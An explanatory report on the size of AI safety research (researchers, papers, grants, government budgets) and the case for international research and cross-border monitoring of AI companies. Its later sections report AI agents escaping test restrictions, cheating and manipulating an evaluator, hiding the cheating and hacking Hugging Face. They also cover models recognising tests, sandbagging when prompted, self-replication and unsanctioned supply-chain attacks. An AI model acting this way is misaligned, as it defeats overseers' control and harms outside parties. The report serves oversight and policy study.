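# Is enough AI safety research being done? The case for international research and cross-border monitoring of AI companies

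## Safety research, monitoring and the three claims at issue

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and remain under human control. Companies, universities, charities and governments do some of it. Research to make AI systems able to do more, known as capabilities research, attracts far more money. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists and some governments have argued that the safety effort is too small, that countries should share the work, and that someone outside both the AI companies and their home countries should monitor what the companies build. Others dispute each of these claims.

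### Who builds the most capable models, and how

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All are American or American-owned, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The other large group is in China and includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are much smaller. A rule would therefore miss most of the leading developers if neither the United States nor China applied it.

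Lawmakers need a definition they can measure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained or started training a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. This total, called training compute, is only a rough measure of a model's ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to write, found that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer as they answer. Computation during use adds nothing to the training total, so a model could fall below the legal threshold and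 still be close to the frontier.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning enormous amounts of text, images and other data. They feed the data to a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) whenever the network makes mistakes. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most safety problems arise because nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Engineers can look at every weight and still not know what the model will do in a new situation.

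In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. They then build it into a product with filters, web access and other software. Some companies let customers use the model only through company servers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the model afterwards. A company can also use a model internally before any customer sees it, so an outside test timed for the public launch may come after the company's own staff have used the model for months.

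### What safety researchers do

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. For example, an AI agent asked to make a faulty program pass its tests could repair the program or delete the tests. If training rewarded only a result with no failed tests, either approach would earn the reward. Alignment researchers look for training methods that reliably lead the agent to repair the program.

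Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, early layers may respond to edges and deeper layers may combine those edges into faces, though no engineer designed those features. Researchers might similarly search a language model for internal activity that accompanies false answers, hoping to catch falsehoods that look plausible in the text.

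An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has an evaluation that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The Indian Express reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much more quickly. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was of how a model will behave in real use.

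Safeguards are barriers against misuse of a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapon instructions. Much of the research consists of breaking them. The British institute's red team, a group that plays the attacker, sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced anthrax-making instructions that it had at first withheld. The team reports such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness.

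Oversight arrangements let people, or other AI systems working for them, watch a model in use and step in. For example, a second model might read every change that a coding agent makes and alert an engineer to the suspicious ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes a plan to test such arrangements by measuring whether an AI system could plant security holes in a developer's own code without the human monitors noticing.

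The line between this work and capabilities research is blurred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. This is an alignment technique, since it conveys goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It also helped turn raw models, which only continue a piece of text, into assistants that follow instructions, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people now use the leading systems every week. A company could honestly count the same engineers as safety or capabilities researchers, so any count of safety researchers depends partly on how the person counting classifies such work.

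### Institutes, monitoring and verification

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It was set up to test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments and other bodies, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They vary greatly in size. The British institute has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, The Indian Express reported. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's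 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The British institute's work on hacking shows what testing involves. Staff first set out how an attacker could do serious damage and which skills an AI system would need in order to help. They have built more than 80 automated evaluations of those skills, and they bring in human experts to push a model further than automated tests can. One of the institute's research teams tries to improve the models' performance in these tests, because a model tested at less than its best would look safer than it is.

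The institute's legal position is much weaker than its technical one. It cannot keep a model off the market, as a medicines regulator can with a drug, or even demand to see one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. Its researchers also receive no information about how the top models are trained and created, so they have to infer a good deal from the finished product.

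Monitoring an AI company means that an outside body regularly collects information about how the company's AI is developed and used. Testing a model that the company has chosen to share is much more limited. A rule requiring developers to notify an authority whenever a system causes harm, nearly causes it or acts outside its permitted scope would be a form of monitoring. Monitoring can take place even if no one has promised anything.

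Verification means checking that a company or state keeps an agreement it has made. For example, if two governments agreed to cap training compute, inspectors could verify the agreement by examining data centres for hidden training runs. The same records may serve both monitoring and verification, but verification is harder because it has to work against a party with a motive to cheat. A monitor can learn a lot from a company's own reports, but very little if the company is dishonest.

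### Three claims that people run together

People often make three claims together: that too little AI safety research is being done, that this research should be international, and that AI companies should be monitored across borders. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

The scientists who met at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 came close to asserting all three claims. Their statement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wrote that adequate safety would need "immense research progress", asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and wanted a global network of research institutions. They also wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data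 centres, track incidents and require independent audits, but they left each government to apply these measures domestically. They asked governments to coordinate internationally and to cooperate on being able to shut down dangerous systems, but not to collect information from companies based in other countries.

A government could accept only the claim about size, believing that it spends far too little on safety research, and still want to keep the work at home. Attackers can use knowledge of how to break a model's safeguards, and a method that makes models more dependable, as human feedback did, can improve a rival's products. Such a government would favour a larger national budget. The British institute already keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

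The case for international research does not depend on there being too little safety research overall. If five institutes each need the same test of AI hacking ability, building it together saves four of them from duplicating the work, whatever their budgets. Governments have endorsed joint research without agreeing to foreign monitoring. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". They encouraged companies to be transparent, accepted that national approaches might differ, and gave no country the right to inspect another country's companies.

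The case for cross-border monitoring does not depend on safety research being underfunded. Australia hosts none of the leading developers, yet in September 2026 its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. A country in that position has reason to want information from a company abroad. People who think research is the wrong remedy and want governments to restrain the companies instead have reason to want it too.

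The claims support one another in places. The scientists at the 2023 dialogue called AI safety a global public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Each possible funder can therefore wait for others to pay, which is a reason to expect too little research and a reason to share the cost. This argument applies to some safety work more than the rest. A company has a commercial motive to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but a much weaker one to study a danger that would mainly affect people who aren't its customers. Monitoring also depends on research, because even an inspector with access to all of a company's models needs tests that give sound results when a model can recognise a test.

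### From Bletchley to the alarm of 2026

The dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its conveners included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

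A smaller meeting on the second day dealt with testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments and ten companies that took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list. Rival countries had endorsed a general statement about risk, but the practical work of testing began among the United States, its allies and their companies.

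Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. The scientists held later dialogues in Beijing and Venice, where Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, joined them, according to the signatory list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Bengio also chaired the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. In its second edition, released in February 2026, he and his colleagues reported that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, though most risk management was still voluntary.

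In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the Security Council the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot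 be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The American and Chinese leaders were not among them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. The Dutch foreign ministry published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It rests on the idea that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

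Three weeks later Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the British institute, warned the prime minister in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also said of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

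Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would seek a G20 agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He wants human control of AI systems, openness from developers and scrutiny by independent experts. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, developers would also have to report incidents. He conceded that the world could not wait a year for the summit. President Trump, whose country hosts most of the companies concerned, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

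## How much safety research is being done

Nobody publishes a running total of AI safety research, so people estimate it by counting researchers, papers, grants or government budgets. Each method misses work that another includes. Researchers, papers and private grants have all grown quickly from a very low base. The work that AI companies do themselves is the hardest to measure.

### Researchers

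The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, puts about 600 people in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The same researcher had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, so the field appears to have grown from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years.

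The researcher used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then looked at their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The guesses for technical staff, in full-time equivalents, were 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of the guesses are unreliable. Apart Research is on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that its figure should be about 18, not 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there did relevant work.

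Some of the apparent growth probably comes from a more thorough search for researchers. For 2016, the newer list has more than 100 technical researchers, while the older one has fewer than 50. A curve fitted to the newer data rises by 21% a year, which would double the technical workforce in about three and a half years.

A bigger difficulty is that the list covers only organisations with a known interest in AI safety. It would probably leave out a computer science professor who spends half the week making language models harder to trick. Several Chinese institutes are also missing.

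An April 2026 review of hiring in AI safety found no reliable headcount for that year, but it estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in the field during 2026. That is about twice as many people as the entire field had employed a year earlier. Not all of them will find jobs. MATS, one of the more prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but the share may be lower for other programmes. Employers are also short of senior researchers to supervise the new ones, so the headcount could grow much faster than the amount of good research.

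A second count of safety staff at the leading companies is much higher. In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3% worked on safety. The 2025 list had 85 technical staff at the first three companies and no entry for xAI.

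Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain most of that gap. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone doing safety-related work, including keeping AI tools secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that reward finding bugs. Even with this broad definition, its estimate was only 3%.

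Headcount measures effort, but it is a poor guide to results because a small team can do important work. Mint points out that a core group of roughly a dozen people at DeepMind, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize.

### Papers

In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to sort every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. There were 55,794 papers, and the model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose every year except 2021, when it stayed level:

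| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: safety (work on frontier AI and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and rated how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The researchers published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case.

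Sorting papers by abstract relies on how authors describe their own work, and the wording matters most where alignment and capabilities research overlap. Alignment training is the second-largest safety topic, with 457 papers. Authors also have more reason to mention safety now that it is popular. That may have inflated the trend, though it could hardly explain a 25-fold rise by itself.

The growth is very uneven. Interpretability leads with 657 papers, and attacks on models and defences against them account for several hundred more. Only 34 papers deal with scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine with control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developers. The true numbers are higher, because much safety work appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. Still, the 8.3% is a very poor measure of how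 much research addresses loss of control.

The paper data also suggest that the headcount leaves out many people who do safety research. The researchers checked the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They confirmed a link for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers, and for only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. They will have missed some links, but most of these papers still seem to come from people whom a list of safety organisations would not capture. Many of those people may work on safety only part of the time.

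An older, still widely quoted figure from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. Semafor reported it along with a figure of 5% for papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021. The 2% and the 8.3% measure different things, so they don't show that safety's share has quadrupled. ETO draws on hundreds of millions of academic articles from far more sources than three conferences. It also had to write its own definition of safety research because, as ETO explains, the field has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

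ETO seems to have counted safety research much more broadly. Safety's share at the three conferences was only 0.7% for 2019 to 2022. ETO credits Carnegie Mellon University alone with 646 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, more than the 585 that the language model found at all three conferences in those years. Tsinghua University in Beijing, second with 588, is not in the 2025 headcount.

The two datasets agree on the direction. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* extended the data to the end of 2023 and found that safety research had grown fast, especially in that last year, but was still a very small part of AI research. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* found that American universities and companies led the field and that Chinese organisations were less prominent than in other areas of AI.

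### Private grants

A survey from the summer of 2026 covers eleven foundations and grant programmes that fund AI safety. Together they gave roughly $550 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses from public information, and a few grants appear twice because one funder gives through another, though according to the survey this probably makes little difference to the total. The money also pays for policy work, advocacy and training, so the amount spent on research is smaller.

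Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about $400 million of this funding, counting only the grants it made public. Most of that money came from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million, and a Swiss foundation called Macroscopic gave about $30 million. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 of the conference safety papers, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, got ten mentions. If Tuna and Moskovitz stopped giving, private funding for the field would shrink drastically.

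The survey's forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much, but some of it is based on weak evidence. The $350 million for Longview, for example, is double the growth in a running total on its website during the first half of the year. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that made no safety grants in 2025 and owns a large stake in OpenAI. If that money arrives, a good part of the new funding for research meant to make OpenAI's products safe will depend on how well OpenAI does financially.

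Spending so much money well may also be difficult. One former grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on choosing AI safety grants. They already pass over promising projects because they don't have time to assess them.

### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest budget of any government body that tests advanced models, about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year, according to Mint. Larger reported sums, such as the £240 million the government granted it in 2025, must cover several years. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers.

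Sources disagree about the budget of its American counterpart, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts it at $15 million without giving a basis for the figure.

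The budget record supports the lower number, putting the centre's funding at $10 million to $11 million. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, within at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) set out a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027.

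American politicians have discussed giving the centre much more money. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the real need was closer to $100 million. More money would not necessarily mean more safety research, because the work that Gates and Szakal describe includes speeding up the worldwide adoption of American AI and analysing Chinese models, as well as testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader.

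Comparisons with other governments are harder. The 2025 headcount includes 50 people for the European Union's AI Office but counts them all as governance staff, so none are in the total for technical research. China has no central body whose budget could be compared with that of the British or American body. Lee and Hedlin explain that several ministries and the internet regulator share oversight of AI, and that many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

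The British and American institutes together spend about $100 million a year. Private funders gave more than five times as much in 2025. This comparison understates government funding a little because it leaves out the ordinary university grants and salaries that pay for some of the conference papers.

### Safety grants and the cost of data centres

All these sums are tiny compared with investment in computing. Capital investments by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta totalled about $410 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres and their chips. The funders' annual total for AI safety, $550 million, is about 0.13% of that.

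Removing the grants that appear twice would lower the percentage slightly, and adding the British and American institutes would raise it to about 0.16%. Neither correction changes the result much, but the ratio has more serious problems.

First, the ratio leaves out safety work inside companies. Nobody outside knows what that work costs, but assuming that each of the 373 people Glass.ai found costs $1 million a year, it would come to $373 million a year. Including this work and the two institutes would raise the ratio to about 0.25%. The computing those people use could add a lot more.

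The ratio also compares research with construction. A data centre serves customers for years, and some of its work has nothing to do with advanced AI. If demand for chatbots doubled, companies would build more data centres even if they did no additional capabilities research, and safety research would seem to have fallen behind. Safety researchers also run experiments on the same chips, so part of the $410 billion supports their work. A good deal of useful research is cheap, and there is no reason to expect the right budget for studying deception in AI models to rise with the price of land or electricity.

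The ratio shows that the technology industry could afford far more safety research than philanthropists now pay for, but not how much more would be useful. To estimate that, it would be better to start by comparing the staff, money and computing power that a single company devotes to safety research with what it devotes to capabilities research.

### What companies do not disclose

The leading companies do not publish the figures for such a comparison. A columnist asked them for staff numbers and, when they declined, turned to Glass.ai for estimates. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then complained that the estimates were too low but again declined to give their own, Mint reported. xAI did not reply.

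Anthropic's complaint has some merit. It said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may well have a job title that doesn't mention safety. But the company could publish its own count, along with the definition of safety work it used. Readers could then dispute the definition but still follow the number from year to year.

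Job adverts are one of the few other clues. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs that companies were advertising in early March by type of work. Research of every kind made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. These figures do not separate safety from capabilities research, and the mix of open roles may differ a lot from the mix of existing staff.

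Safety research needs computing power as well as staff, because experiments on large models use a great deal of it. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling future AI systems, and publicly promised safety research 20% of its computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that the team lasted less than a year and never received the promised resources. By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

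The public learned about the missing computing power from journalists. OpenAI had given a percentage but did not regularly publish how much computing the team used, so outsiders could not check the promise while it was still in force. In 2023, scientists demanded that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Outsiders would not be able to tell if a company missed that target either, even by a wide margin.

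## What safety research has achieved so far

Companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge their safety work by its budget, so it makes sense to look at results as well. Researchers have made some of the leading models much harder to misuse, and they can often reduce a fault once somebody has found it. There is much less evidence that their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

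### The AI Security Institute's letter

The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell, based their letter of 29 November 2026 on three years of research into what advanced models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. They also used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The prime minister asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

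The Straits Times reported that the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, they added that no known method fully ensures that AI models always act as their developers intend. That claim is modest, since engineers in any field rarely offer complete guarantees. The lack of reliable evidence about substantially more capable systems is more worrying. Today's techniques may prove adequate for them, but a company that started training such a system now could not know that in advance.

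In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise this, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the letter. A good test result therefore can't rule out that the model behaves worse outside tests, though this doesn't prove that it does. Newer models also solve more complex tasks without writing out the intermediate steps, so researchers have less text to check for signs of misbehaviour.

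About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read about 50 of those. Many of the flags may be false alarms, and the reviewers may pick out the most suspicious cases. But if they chose the 50 at random and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the flagged transcripts, or nearly 6,000, were serious.

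The alternative is to have AI systems do more of the checking, but they are not very good at it yet. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of the known rule violations in one version of the test and 51% in another, ai-monitor reported. A monitor that misses a fifth of violations is still useful, especially if several different monitors check the same work. It would be much less useful against a model that could predict which violations the monitor would miss.

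The directors were concerned about supervision mainly because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the research. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents did nearly six eight-hour days of work for each day the researcher worked, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The agents finished almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast because of this AI use.

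Anthropic has not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing new models, according to Inc. Russia. The trend toward automation would end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which then designs another, without human involvement. Safety could suffer long before that if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

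De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that they could not say when development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures are the developers' own assessments. AI companies have commercial reasons to report that their models do a lot of valuable work, so the figures on automation deserve more caution than the institute's own test results.

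Some safety researchers inside the companies take a similar view of current methods. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement that nobody can check. His statement about the missing plan carries more weight, since he works on the problem at a company that would benefit from saying it had one.

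### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members were appointed by the UN General Assembly.

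In July about 1,200 of the agents coordinated over five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

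The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the incident to examine how people might lose control of AI. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The agents pursued a better evaluation result by means OpenAI had not intended. They had the hacking skills to do it, and weak barriers let them reach the outside world.

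Each condition calls for a different kind of safety work. Alignment researchers try to prevent the misaligned goal. Developers could also withhold dangerous skills from a model, although this is difficult when those skills overlap with the programming ability customers want. Security engineers work on the environment. Removing any one condition would probably have prevented the attack, so developers can prevent some serious incidents without completely solving alignment.

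The panel offered two explanations for what went wrong. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its developers intended, or reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that assigns the reward.

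Both readings are probably partly right. Better isolation would have contained these agents, and companies already know a lot about isolating computers. But it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. Isolation also gets harder as agents become better at finding loopholes, and agents need some access to real systems to do useful work. The panel did not settle whether today's safeguards would hold against agents that knew how they worked and could plan a way past them.

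The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it made no recommendations. It concluded that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence either way.

The incident began in a hacking exercise, where agents are expected to attack things, so it may not be typical of ordinary office assistants, which don't routinely look for security flaws. However, the agents went past the limits of the exercise.

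The British institute later tested whether this kind of behaviour was becoming less common. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes hacking evaluations run in a full simulation, where the model could not affect real systems. Staff watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise made through software or services those targets depended on, known as supply-chain attacks. Astra made such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

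The institute had switched off the filters that block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them, so these percentages do not estimate how often Astra would attack someone in normal use. A model might also have acted differently if it recognised that the targets were simulated. The comparison between models is more informative than either rate alone, and on this measure OpenAI's more capable model behaved worse than its predecessors.

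### Safeguards that take longer to defeat

The best evidence of progress is in preventing people from misusing AI. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts tried to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, this took 40 times as much expert effort with the newer model.

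That is a large improvement in half a year. It would deter many casual attackers, and it gives a company more time to notice somebody who keeps trying. Developers had three advantages: they knew which requests they wanted to block, outside experts kept showing them where the barriers failed, and they could measure whether each repair helped.

However, the institute found that safeguards varied between models, and its experts still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. The fortyfold increase applies to two models and some categories of request, so it is weak evidence about other companies' models or other kinds of misuse. It also measures human effort, and ten hours of expert time may not remain a serious obstacle for long if attackers can get AI systems to do more of the work.

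Models that anyone can download create another difficulty, because a filter on one company's servers has no effect on a model run elsewhere. According to external data cited by the AI Security Institute, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by less than a year, unless developers of open models find ways to safeguard theirs too. Even a few months' delay could give hospitals or software companies time to prepare.

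The same research was less encouraging about loss of control. Models' success rate in the institute's self-replication tests, which measure whether they can copy themselves to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Some models could also deliberately underperform in an evaluation when testers prompted them to. At the time, the institute had no evidence that models attempted either spontaneously.

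That last finding dates from 2025 and is now old. In 2026, OpenAI agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it without anyone telling them to. This was neither self-replication nor deliberate underperformance, so it doesn't contradict the institute's finding, but it makes it less reassuring. Capabilities have also advanced quickly since then. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months in the institute's earlier tests and in under five months by February 2026. The strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

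### What developers' own results show

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. In recent system cards, they rate the risk from misalignment as low. These ratings deserve some weight because a developer knows how it trained the model and has usually had longer to study it than any outside tester.

A model may be rated low risk because it has no tendency to pursue harmful goals, or because it has some such tendency but lacks the ability or opportunity to do much damage. The second reason becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable and companies give their agents more permissions. A low rating for today's model is therefore compatible with the British institute's warning about substantially more capable systems.

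Another problem is that developers rate their own models. Inc. Russia, citing the institute's letter, reported that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. The developers may well be right about their current models, but companies can miss important things too. OpenAI, for example, learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from the victim.

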